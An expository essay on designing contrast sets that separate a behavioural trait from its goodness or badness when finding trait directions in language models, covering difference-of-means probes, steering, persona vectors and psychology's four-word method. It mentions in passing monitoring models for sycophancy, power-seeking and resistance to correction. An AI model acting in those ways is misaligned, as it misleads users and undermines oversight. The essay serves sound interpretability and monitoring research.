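# Contrast sets that separate a behavioral trait from its goodness or badness

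## What trait directions are and why badness gets into them

A trait direction is a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that goes with a way of behaving, such as dishonesty, manipulation or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). To find one, researchers collect texts that show the trait and texts that do not, record what the model computes as it processes each text, and subtract one group's average from the other's. They can then use the direction to watch a model for signs of the trait, or to push its output toward or away from it. The method takes little compute and is popular, but the texts that show a trait like dishonesty are usually also the bad ones, so the pattern may have as much to do with badness as with the trait.

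A researcher might build a direction for dishonesty by contrasting malicious lies with kind truths. For example, a seller who knows a car's brakes are failing tells the buyer it is safe, while a friend gently points out a mistake in a job application. The direction may separate these texts without an error and still be a poor lie detector, because the two sets differ in malice as well as truthfulness. A direction that responded only to malice would separate them just as well. It would flag a true but vicious insult and miss a white lie, such as a guest praising a dinner they disliked.

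Here, a trait is a way of behaving that one can describe without praise or blame, such as saying what one believes to be false. Valence is how good or bad people judge an item to be. To keep valence out of the dishonesty direction, one can choose texts in which dishonesty and valence vary independently, with both kind and malicious lies and both gentle and hurtful truths. Researchers have tried parts of this procedure, but nobody appears to have published all of it for lies, blunt criticism, manipulation and sycophancy together.

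The term "contrast set" for such a collection comes from the testing of language systems. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed that test makers slightly edit some of their test items, usually just enough to change the right answer, and check whether a system's answers change too. The sets discussed here are used to find directions rather than to grade systems, but both kinds depend on changing only the one intended thing.

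### From texts to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model used in several of the studies below, each activation has 3,584 entries, so it is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space.

The standard way to get a direction out of these points is a difference of means. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each trait they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) in favor of the trait and five against it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions. That gave 150 activations on each side, which they read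 at the last token before the model's answer. With m₊ for the average on the trait side and m₋ for the average on the other, the direction is

d = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

where the division only sets the length to 1.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so 0.2 would be large for unrelated vectors.

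A direction can also serve as a probe, a simple classifier that takes the dot product of the direction with a new text's activation and treats a high score as a sign of the trait. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random text with the trait above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank texts without the trait higher. Steering uses the direction to change the model's activations as it writes. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, added a multiple α of the trait vector to the activations, raised α in steps from 0 to 2.5, and had a language model score how strongly the trait showed.

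A little arithmetic shows what the choice of texts does to all this. Assume, as a simplification, that lying shifts the activation by a fixed vector τ, that malice shifts it by a fixed vector β at right angles to τ, and that the shifts add up. If a share p₊ of the lies is malicious and a share p₋ of the truths is, the difference of means (before anyone rescales it) comes to

v = τ + (p₊ − p₋) β

If all the lies are malicious and all the truths are kind, p₊ is 1, p₋ is 0, and v = τ + β. Suppose malice affects the activations more than lying does, so that β has length 2 and τ has length 1. If a kind truth scores 0, a malicious lie scores 5, a cruel truth 4 and a white lie 1. This direction has an AUROC of 1 on the texts that produced it, but an AUROC of 0 on white lies against cruel truths, because every cruel truth scores higher than every white lie. Real activations are noisier and may not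 add up this neatly. Still, the formula shows that a researcher can remove β, however long it is, by making malice equally common among the lies and the truths, so that p₊ − p₋ is zero.

### How the persona-vector recipe lets badness in

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presented an automated version of the procedure that needs only a trait's name and description. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 240 traits and included the template, so readers can trace step by step how badness gets into the directions.

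The recipe starts with five pairs of opposed system prompts, written by a language model. Under the template, the negative prompt in each pair must request the opposite behavior, not just omit the trait. In the template's example, for the trait "impolite", the positive prompt requests answers that are "impolite or harsh" and the negative prompt requests polite and respectful ones. So even before the model answers, the prompts differ in harshness, which hurts people, as well as impoliteness. The power-seeking prompts of Nghiem and colleagues have the same flaw. One instructs the model to maximize its own influence, and its opposite instructs it to be "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight". Corrigibility, the acceptance of correction by people, is another of their seven traits, so any opposition between the power-seeking and corrigibility directions comes partly from the wording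 of the prompts.

The model then answers a set of questions, 40 per trait in the template, under both kinds of prompt. The 30 that Nghiem and colleagues used include "Is it ever okay to lie?" and one about a coworker who takes credit for the asker's work. In questions like these, somebody's interests are at stake, so an answer that shows a suspect trait will often wrong someone. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, told the model that wrote their scenarios to avoid any in which one response is more ethical, and had another model check the results. The check still flagged an ethical downside at one end of 54 out of 402 trait scales.

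When a model writes the answers itself, its training can keep it from showing harmful traits. Geng and colleagues first simply instructed Qwen 2.5-7B to show each trait, and for 18 of those 54 scales they got fewer than ten usable answers for the harmful end. Zeng and colleagues got no usable examples of "evil" from the open model gpt-oss-20b, which refused when the system prompt contained the word. Geng and colleagues then had their model play fictional characters, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", and got enough usable answers for every harmful end. But Baelish is also a traitor, so answers in his voice are likely to show treachery as well as cunning.

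A judge, also a language model, then scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and only clear cases are kept. Lu and colleagues kept a trait if at least ten pairs differed by 50 points or more; Geng and colleagues kept answers that scored below 30 or above 70. The judge is instructed in the template to consider only the trait, so nobody records how kind or harmful the answers are, or knows how far the two sets of answers differ in valence. The filter may widen that difference if the most blatant examples of a trait are also the nastiest.

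Averaging mostly cancels the variation in topic, length and phrasing within each pile, but the difference in valence between the piles remains in the direction. Collecting more answers shrinks the direction's random error but does not reduce the error from valence.

Anthropic checked the result by steering. With the "evil" vector added, the model started to talk about unethical acts, and with the "sycophancy" vector it flattered the user. This shows that the vectors affect behavior, but it is weak evidence about what they represent, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. In two models and for five traits, they found that vectors pointing in clearly different directions had the same effect on behavior. The mixed vector τ + β from the arithmetic above could well pass a steering test for dishonesty, since adding it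 would make the model lie, though the lies would tend to be cruel.

### Trait directions cluster by desirability

If badness gets into trait directions, the directions for different bad traits should resemble each other and point away from the directions for good traits. Nghiem and colleagues measured the cosine between every pair of their seven directions. The table gives the average for each model.

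| Model | Among honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility | Among sycophancy, power-seeking, confidence | Between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | +0.37 | +0.29 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.38 | +0.21 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.24 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.38 | +0.37 | −0.45 |

The pattern is clear in three models and weaker in Qwen, where the directions for undesirable traits are barely similar to each other on average. Some individual pairs are more extreme than the averages, and the two most opposed directions in Gemma have a cosine of −0.66. These results call for some caution because the directions change somewhat when the prompts are reworded. When a language model paraphrased all the prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones, and for power-seeking in Qwen the cosine was only 0.65.

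Confidence fits least well in the undesirable group. Stating a view firmly isn't immoral, and people tend to like it in a surgeon or a pilot. The prompts may have elicited overconfidence, or the grouping may reflect what developers want from an assistant more than moral goodness. Developers want assistants to hedge a good deal.

The trait vectors of Lu and colleagues give some support to that second reading. They took all 240 vectors in each of three larger models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the vectors vary most, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. Four components accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did in Llama. The first component was similar in all three models, with traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial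 and bitter at the other. In Llama, where it runs from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter, it could fairly be called good against bad. That label fits Gemma less well, because the far end there also includes "whimsical" and "goofy", which aren't vices. Lu and colleagues interpret the component as similarity to the default assistant. Since developers train the assistant toward traits they approve of, that interpretation is hard to distinguish from good against bad with these data.

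Geng and colleagues compared a model with people. Volunteers on a website had rated fictional characters on hundreds of scales such as cowardly–brave, and the researchers used the ratings of 2,000 characters to compute which traits people see as going together. They then built directions for 385 of the same scales in Qwen 2.5-7B. The model's pattern of similarity between traits correlated with the human one at 0.77, or 0.71 after they removed near-synonyms. In the model, the leading component (37% of the variation) ran from knowledgeable, precise and diligent to ignorant, vague and lazy. The next one (22%) ran from warm, kind and cheerful to cold, cruel and gloomy. Psychologists found the same two dimensions in human judgments in 1968 and described them as an intellectual and a social form of good and bad. A trait direction can therefore pick up more than one kind of badness, and a text can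 be bad in one way and good in the other, as with flattery, which is usually warm.

Desirability alone also fails to predict the cosines of some trait pairs. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality vectors, lists a cosine of +0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless", as desirability would predict. But it also lists +0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", even though most people like the first trait and not the second. A stereotype about extraverts explains that figure better than a good-versus-bad axis does.

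Steering experiments show that these overlaps affect what a model writes. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models along the Big Five, the five broad dimensions of personality that psychologists use most. Steering openness up also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism, all changes that most people would call improvements. In LLaMA-3-8B, steering openness up rather than down raised openness by 3.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered neuroticism by 3.5 points.

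Bhandari and colleagues then made the five directions orthogonal, which removed all linear overlap but did not separate the traits in behavior. Openness now moved by 2.9 points and neuroticism still by 3.0, and the text became less fluent. Part of the shift in scores could be a halo effect in the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which may rate a pleasant answer higher on every good trait.

### Stimuli, model or meaning

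Three things could explain why trait directions tilt toward good or bad. What we should expect better texts to achieve depends on which explanation is right.

The simplest explanation is that the badness comes from the stimuli, the texts that researchers compare. The power-seeking prompts are a clear case. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) provides another. It found that directions for different kinds of moral concern in the OLMo family of models had an average cosine of 0.26, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The cosine between the moral directions rose when the supposedly neutral comparison texts accidentally carried some moral content. If the stimuli are the only cause, the tilt should vanish once good and bad items are equally common on both sides.

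The best evidence for this explanation comes from a study that used no contrasting texts. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained 24 copies of a base model (a model with no assistant training), each toward a different trait, and measured how training had shifted the activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between the resulting directions were positive, largely because every kind of training caused a common drift. Once they removed this drift, traits that had behaved as opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs. This is hard to reconcile with a good-versus-bad axis that every trait must share. However, the study used only one base model and an early version of the dataset, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that none of their training examples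 cleanly isolated a single trait.

On the rival view, the badness is in the model. Training may have given the model a general distinction between approved and disapproved output, and any text with a disapproved trait triggers it, whatever else the text contains. Zeng and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this when they asked a psychologist, who had not seen their results, which of 17 clinician behaviors are desirable. The psychologist approved of seven. Both tested models showed six of those seven by default, and neither showed any of the ten undesirable behaviors. For such models, a text with an undesirable trait also departs from the default behavior, so a direction for the trait can pick up that departure.

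A model can also represent valence when no behavioral trait is involved. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that the leading component of emotion vectors in two open models follows human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, although the axis changes from layer to layer. If the model itself adds valence to trait directions, some of it will remain even when the texts are well balanced. If assistant training is the source, the effect should be weaker in base models.

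Lu and colleagues made one such comparison, for character roles in Gemma 2 27B, and found nearly identical vectors in the base and assistant versions. But they gave the base model answers that the assistant version had written. The match shows that both versions represent the same texts similarly, but we can infer little from it about what the base model's own answers would have contained.

The remaining possibility is that badness is part of the trait's meaning. "Dishonest" is a reproach, and a model that didn't learn this would misunderstand the word. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions for 32 pairs of opposites, such as soft/hard and beautiful/ugly, and compared them with ratings of 360 words by 1,750 Americans. Pairs of directions had high cosines where the corresponding human scales were correlated, and the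 leading component ran from positive to negative evaluation, as it has in human ratings since the 1950s. Steering a word along one direction also shifted how the model rated it on the others, in proportion to the cosine between the directions. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) had reported a similar structure in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, which examined the token embeddings that a model looks up before any other computation.

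These studies concern single words, and a direction from whole conversations might behave differently. If their findings carry over, the tilt should appear in both base and assistant models and be about as strong as the association in people's minds. Removing all of the tilt would then damage the trait direction, because some of it would be part of the trait itself.

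## Deciding what belongs to the trait and what belongs to its judgment

Before researchers can balance good and bad examples of a trait, they need a definition that doesn't imply the trait is good or bad. This is hard because most trait words combine description with judgment. Someone who calls a person "stingy" is saying that the person spends little, and is also expressing disapproval. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they tried to work out how much of our impression of a person is description and how much is liking or disliking.

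### Four words instead of two

In 1967 the psychologist Dean Peabody separated a trait from the judgment of it by using four words where a questionnaire would normally use two. For example, cautious and timid people both avoid risks, and bold and rash people both take them, but "cautious" and "bold" are compliments and "timid" and "rash" are criticisms. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* (Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa, 2025) illustrates the method with generous and extravagant people, who spend freely, and thrifty and stingy people, who don't.

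Suppose that people's response to each word is the sum of a descriptive part d, for risk-taking, and an evaluative part e:

bold = d + e

rash = d − e

cautious = −d + e

timid = −d − e

The ordinary pair of opposites, bold minus timid, gives 2d + 2e, the same kind of mixture as subtracting kind truths from malicious lies. Using all four words separates the description from the evaluation, since (bold + rash) − (cautious + timid) gives 4d and (bold + cautious) − (rash + timid) gives 4e.

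Comparing the four words also tests the assumption that the trait and judgment parts add up. If they do, bold − rash and cautious − timid should both equal 2e. If one gap is larger, the size of the judgment's effect depends on the behavior, and there is no single e to subtract.

Peabody had people infer one trait from another, such as whether a cautious person is more likely to be bold or timid. Someone guided by liking would answer "bold", since "cautious" and "bold" are both compliments, and someone guided by description would answer "timid". Peabody argued that psychologists had overemphasized evaluation. Rosenberg and Olshan, and separately Felipe, then published their own evidence, and Peabody (1970) reviewed all the evidence in *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception*. He concluded that evaluation and description are about equally important in determining which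 traits people expect to occur together. In separate judgments, description matters more if the descriptive link is strong, and it gains weight when people combine several traits. The weights therefore seem to change with the task, which counts against a simple sum with fixed weights. Researchers should likewise check whether additive arithmetic holds for trait directions.

In 1967, Peabody left out words that don't have the three partners they need, including adjectives about achievement and affiliation. He returned to them in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), in which ten undergraduates made inferences from 120 traits to 55 scales. The factors behind the scales mixed description and evaluation, but he could rotate them (describe the same data with different axes) into general evaluation plus several descriptive dimensions. *Some Determinants of Factor Structures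 From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (Peabody and Goldberg, 1989) did the same for the three largest factors in seven data sets. These rotations show that the separation is possible, but the researchers chose the axes. *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives* (Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody) provides better evidence that description has a structure of its own. It controlled for evaluation by different methods in English and German, and found two similar descriptive factors in both languages.

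A quick first test of any trait is to look for four words, a favorable and an unfavorable one for each end of the trait. For example, speaking one's mind can be called "candid" or "tactless", and holding back can be called "tactful" or "evasive". Cruelty fails this test because English has no obvious compliment for someone who enjoys causing pain. Even when all four words exist, they may differ in more than judgment. A timid person, for instance, is usually afraid, but a cautious person need not be.

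### Questionnaire items in neutral wording

Contrast sets consist of sentences and conversations, so a closer precedent is the rewriting of questionnaire items. In theory the Big Five personality dimensions are independent, but people's scores on them correlate. In *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009) found that one general factor accounted for almost all of this shared variation in three questionnaires. The factor was related to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

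They then reworded the items so that neither answer was clearly better. "Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", and "Avoid contact with others" became "Feel at ease even with being alone". The new items were much less desirable, and the five factors remained. People low in social desirability answered both versions in much the same way, while people high in it changed their answers considerably more.

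For a longer inventory built by the same method, Swedish students rated how desirable each item sounded on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. The original items averaged 6.55 and the reworded ones 5.67. Adding a general factor to a statistical model of people's answers improved the model's fit by 0.118 for the original Swedish items and by 0.006 for the reworded ones, on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

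In 2016 Bäckström and Björklund found that the general factor was robust in a standard inventory and unreliable in a neutralized one, and that it returned when they made the neutral items evaluative again. This is good evidence that the wording caused the general factor. A similar experiment on a language model would help show whether the texts also make trait directions cluster by desirability.

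The comparison is limited because a person filling in a questionnaire may want to look good, and a model reading someone else's text has no obvious equivalent motive. It is a better fit for language models that score texts. Bäckström reports in *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness* that people whose self-ratings follow the general factor also tend to rate others that way. A judge model with the same habit would produce the halo effect mentioned earlier.

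Some judgment also remains after rewording. The neutral items still averaged above 5, and items about anxiety and depression were undesirable in both versions. Undergraduates neutralized items by following written instructions, but Bäckström and Björklund call the method "no miracle cure" in *Social desirability in personality inventories*. Another problem, I think, is that somebody who is *only* pleased by systematic order is fussier than somebody who likes order.

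The rewrite removed some of the praise by describing a slightly different person, and a writer who tries to make sycophancy or manipulation sound neutral can easily do the same.

### Four senses of good and bad

A text can be neutral in one sense and loaded in another, so a designer has to say which kind of valence they mean. At least four matter here:

- the moral worth of the act
- the tone of the words
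- the effect on the person who receives them
- whether people approve of the behavior in an AI assistant

A white lie can be judged differently on its tone, its effect and its morality. Suppose a woman comes home with a new haircut and asks her husband what he thinks. He thinks it looks awful, but he mutters that it's great without looking up from his phone. The tone is poor. The effect is good, at least for the evening, because she believes him and stops worrying. People disagree about the morality, since some regard such lies as harmless or even kind and others object to all lying. If she sent a photo to a chatbot and got the same answer, its developers would probably call it sycophancy and try to train it out.

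Small edits to the story change one kind of valence at a time. If the husband looks up and smiles, only the tone improves. If she has a job interview the next morning and could still have had the haircut fixed, the lie harms her, though the words and tone are the same. The effect also depends on how far ahead one looks, so the designer has to choose a time frame too.

With several kinds of valence, the earlier formula for the difference of means gets one term for each:

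v = τ + Σₖ (p₊ₖ − p₋ₖ) βₖ

The symbols mean the same as before, except that each kind of badness k now has its own shares and shift. Making warm and cold texts equally common on both sides removes the term for tone and does not change the other three. A designer can vary one kind of badness and hold the others constant, which also sets the terms for those others to zero.

Whoever rates the texts needs to know which kind is meant. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) tested this with the word "sentiment", which researchers use for emotion, for opinion and for good and bad in general. Burnham had three models of that time label tweets for sentiment, for emotional valence and for the writer's stance toward a politician. The models mostly treated "sentiment" as emotion. A researcher who used their sentiment labels to measure opinion could expect at most about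 two-thirds of them to be right. Asking for the intended quantity by name improved the labels, greatly for stance in the two larger models and slightly for emotion. Asking for texts to be rated "good or bad" risks the same confusion, especially because language models partly mix moral value with grammatical and economic value.

### When the judgment is part of the meaning

Some philosophers would object that certain traits can't be separated from their goodness or badness without becoming different traits. In 1985 Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" for concepts like courage and treachery, which both describe and evaluate, in contrast to "thin" ones like good and wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams held that facts about the world control how we apply thick concepts, and that applying one typically indicates a reason to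 act. If "manipulative" is a thick concept, a neutral version of manipulation may not be manipulation.

The best-known argument for this view comes from John McDowell, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains it. If "manipulative" meant some neutral description plus a mark of disapproval, and the description alone settled which acts it covers, then an outsider who had no idea why anyone objects to manipulation could still learn to use the word correctly. But an outsider who is told that it means influencing people without their noticing will apply it to a dentist who chats to distract a nervous patient. We could revise the description to exclude the dentist, but McDowell claims that nobody could reliably predict whether the word applies to the next case without understanding the objection. If he is right, no neutral description covers exactly the acts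 that competent speakers call manipulative.

This doesn't prove that description and judgment are inseparable. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyze thick concepts into separate descriptive and evaluative parts, though in their analysis the evaluation partly determines which acts qualify. Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford entry, goes further and argues that the judgment isn't part of the word's meaning. He thinks listeners assume the judgment because people rarely use such words neutrally. Matti Eklund supports this view with the example of someone who sensibly complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes that it will be next year. But Väyrynen also thinks that neutral paraphrases of thick terms are rarely available, partly because what counts as rude or generous changes with the context. So both sides give a designer reason to doubt that a one-line definition will match ordinary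 usage.

Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested how closely a judgment is tied to the word for a trait. They showed people sentences in which a speaker describes someone's behavior with a word such as "rude" and then denies saying anything negative about it. The 779 people in the analysis rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

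| What the speaker said and then took back | Average contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| Behavior was cruel, but nothing negative meant | 8.05 |
| Behavior was manipulative, but nothing negative meant | 6.93 |
| Behavior was honest, but nothing positive meant | 5.12 |
| Something that follows from a word's meaning (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| Something merely suggested ("some cookies" suggests not all) | 3.04 |

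"Cruel" had the highest rating of the twelve trait words and "honest" the lowest, which is encouraging for separating truthfulness from goodness. Negative words averaged 7.29 and positive ones 5.98. In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) attribute this gap to social expectations. We expect ordinary decency, so calling someone "honest" can simply mean that they did what anyone should, while calling someone "cruel" nearly always blames them. However, *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), a study of English, Dutch and Italian, found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms. It also found that thick terms behave differently from descriptive words with the same emotional valence, so matching words on how pleasant they are is not enough to match them on judgment.

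The contradiction ratings don't settle the philosophical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may reject a flat denial and still accept a less direct way of suspending the judgment, like the complaint about the carnival. But whichever theory is right, a contrast-set prompt that contains the word "manipulative" will probably convey disapproval.

### Stipulating a neutral core

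The obvious reply to the objection is that researchers can stipulate a behavior, such as influencing someone by means one hides from them, and look for a direction for that instead of for everything English speakers call manipulation. Kind and malicious cases then both count, because the definition covers both.

I think this reply works for lying, where the stipulated behavior is close to what most people mean by the word.

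Separating the trait from its judgment works less well for manipulation. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from manipulating customers is worried about the objectionable cases. A detector for hidden influence that flagged the planning of a surprise party would be correct by its own definition but unhelpful to the company.

A stipulated definition can also contain an unnoticed verdict. Applying "improper influence", "excessive praise" or "unfair criticism" requires judging what is proper, excessive or fair, even though the phrases look like descriptions. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, courage also contains a verdict, because it means accepting a risk for the sake of goods that outweigh it. One way to check for a hidden verdict is to give the definition to two people who disagree about the ethics, such as someone who approves of white lies and someone who condemns them. If they sort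 the same texts in the same way, the definition probably doesn't depend on the verdict.

Cases of a trait may have nothing in common except what is wrong with them, which philosophers call shapelessness. If manipulation is shapeless, guilt-tripping, false urgency and flattery share no neutral feature that a direction could track. Researchers can test for this by building the direction from some of these tactics and trying it on the others. If it fails on those, that would suggest either that the definition covers several different behaviors or that the model doesn't represent them as one.

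The definitions in the table are stipulated for building contrast sets and are not analyses of the English words. For harsh criticism, a blunt tone is part of the behavior, so the designer has to vary something else. Sycophancy is usually warm in tone even though people disapprove of it, so tone is the first thing to vary. The last definition is the least secure because philosophers dispute what counts as manipulation.

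| Trait | Neutral definition | Kind of valence to vary | Is a good instance possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Stating what one believes to be false so that the listener will believe it | Effect on the listener, and moral worth | Yes: telling a violent man that one doesn't know where his wife is |
| Harsh criticism | Stating a fault in someone's work or conduct without softening it | Effect on the recipient | Yes: telling a trainee surgeon that her knots will slip |
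| Sycophancy | Fitting what one says to the listener's views or wishes instead of one's own assessment | Tone first, then effect on the listener | Sometimes: praising a dying man's unpublished novel; rarely approved of in an AI assistant |
| Manipulation | Influencing someone's choice by means that one hides from them | Moral worth of the aim, and effect on the person; tone separately | Disputed: inventing an errand to keep a drunk friend from driving |

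## Crossing trait and valence, and checking that the crossing worked

Once a researcher has a neutral definition of the trait and has chosen a sense of good and bad, they can ask two things about any text: does it show the trait, and is it good or bad? The answers sort texts into four cells. For lying, with the effect on the listener as the kind of valence, the cells look like this:

| | Good for the listener | Bad for the listener |
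|---|---|---|
| Lie | A man thinks his sister's speech dragged but tells her it went well | A seller knows a car's brakes are failing but says they are fine |
| Truth | A friend points out a mistake in a job application | A man tells his sister, minutes before her wedding, that nobody likes the groom |

In a natural set, the trait and badness go together as they usually do, so the texts are harmful lies and helpful truths. A crossed set also includes kind lies and hurtful truths, called reversed items because they break the usual link, and has the same number of texts in each of the four cells. Crossed sets can be small. The ones that cross morality with grammar and price, described in a later section, have 68 sentences each.

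### A model of the four cells

Let t be +1 for a text with the trait and −1 for a text without it, and let v be +1 for a bad text and −1 for a good one. A simple model of the activation h is

h = tT + vV + tvI + noise

T is the effect of the trait on the activation, and V is the effect of badness. I is the interaction, which is present if lying changes the activation differently when the lie is malicious than when it is kind. All texts also share a constant part, which cancels when we subtract one average from another. Because the codes run from −1 to +1, adding the trait to a text moves its activation by 2T, so T and V are half of the τ and β used earlier.

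Write v̄₊ for the average of v among texts with the trait and v̄₋ for its average among the rest. Subtracting the average activation without the trait from the average with it gives

difference of means = 2T + (v̄₊ − v̄₋)V + (v̄₊ + v̄₋)I

The last term adds the averages because t reverses the sign of the interaction in texts without the trait. If half the texts show the trait, half are bad, and the two labels have a correlation of φ, then v̄₊ is φ, v̄₋ is −φ, and the difference of means is 2(T + φV). The correlation φ is 1 in a natural set and 0 in a crossed one.

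The interaction drops out of this result, however large it is, because the set has as many good texts as bad ones. It doesn't drop out if the set has more of one than the other. For example, if three-quarters of the lies and three-quarters of the truths are bad, φ is still 0, but the difference of means is 2T + I. The difference is 2(T + I) with only bad texts and 2(T − I) with only good ones.

A shortcut from image recognition has this drawback. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises researchers to take all the examples for a concept from one class of images, since the vector otherwise mixes the concept with others that correlate with it. Someone who did this for lying could compare malicious lies with hurtful truths, which would remove V without the need to write any kind lies but would leave all of I.

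Interactions can be large. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, applied the same model to sentences that give two people a color each. In a middle layer of the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the interaction between the two colors made up 82% of the combined squared length of the three vectors. The direction for one person's color nearly reversed (a cosine of −0.82) when the other person's color changed. In a grammar task, the interaction stayed below 10%. If lying and malice interacted as strongly as the two colors, T would average two almost opposite directions and describe neither kind lies nor malicious ones. Equal cells keep badness out of the difference of means, but they don't guarantee that the trait has a single direction. A later section tests this by comparing the trait direction within good items with the one within bad items.

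But a small interaction between trait and valence is normal and needn't mean that the texts are faulty. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word and its grammatical class made separate contributions that added up. Networks with a nonlinear step often represented a slight interaction anyway. In six pretrained language models, the interaction between a word and its part of speech made up 10 to 24% of the measured structure and partly shared directions with both main effects.

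Researchers can compute I from the four cell averages, with the same kind of sums that Peabody's four words allowed:

I = ¼ [(malicious lies − kind lies) − (hurtful truths − kind truths)]

Random noise makes such a vector look longer than it is. To avoid this, Houghton and colleagues computed each component once in each half of their data and took the dot product of the two results, so that the noise in the two halves canceled out.

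### How much imbalance matters

Suppose T and V are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, the same proportions as in the earlier example. The cosine between the trait direction and V is then 2φ / √(1 + 4φ²).

| φ | Bad items among the lies | Bad items among the truths | Cosine with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

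A 60/40 split gives a cosine of 0.37, far above the few hundredths expected from unrelated vectors, even though the set may look balanced at a glance. If V were only as long as T, the cosine would still be 0.20. Tossing a coin for each item isn't good enough either, so it is safer to fix the counts. With 100 lies and 100 truths, chance alone typically produces a φ of about 0.07 in either direction, and so a cosine of about 0.14 in magnitude.

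The effect on reversed items is worse than it looks from the cosines. Along the direction T + φV, a kind lie scores 1 − 4φ and a hurtful truth scores 4φ − 1. At a φ of 0.2 these come to 0.2 and −0.2, while a malicious lie scores 1.8 and a kind truth −1.8, so a little noise would be enough to mix up the reversed items. At a φ of 0.25, where 62.5% of the lies and 37.5% of the truths are bad, kind lies and hurtful truths score the same, and at any higher φ hurtful truths score higher than kind lies.

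The same thing happens with image models, where it is easier to see. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction that also changes a person's sex because it was built from pairs such as a young woman and an old man. Its remedy is to ask the language model that writes the pairs to balance them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for the two point in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator toward neckties also adds facial hair.

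A trained classifier is less affected by moderate imbalance than a difference of means is. A moderately unbalanced set contains both kind and malicious lies, so valence varies among items with the same label, and a classifier can give less weight to directions that vary within a label. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, makes this correction. In the example above, with noise of standard deviation 1 added in every direction, it lowers the cosine with V from 0.37 to 0.08 when φ is 0.2 and from 0.71 to 0.24 when φ is 0.5. The cosine is still 0.72 when φ is 0.9, and when φ is 1 it is 0.89, the same as without the correction.

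In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then gradually increased the correlation between two of the labels, such as positive sentiment and science. In two small models, probes for each concept held up until the correlation reached about 0.5, then got worse. Crossing is still needed with a classifier. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept, even with equal numbers of examples with and without it.

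### When two labels coincide

When φ is 1, no training method can separate the trait from its valence. If every lie in the set is bad and every truth is good, a probe for lies and a probe for badness are trained on the same texts with the same labels, so they are the same probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more texts of the same kind doesn't help, and a perfect score on new ones doesn't show which label the probe learned, because the two labels agree there too.

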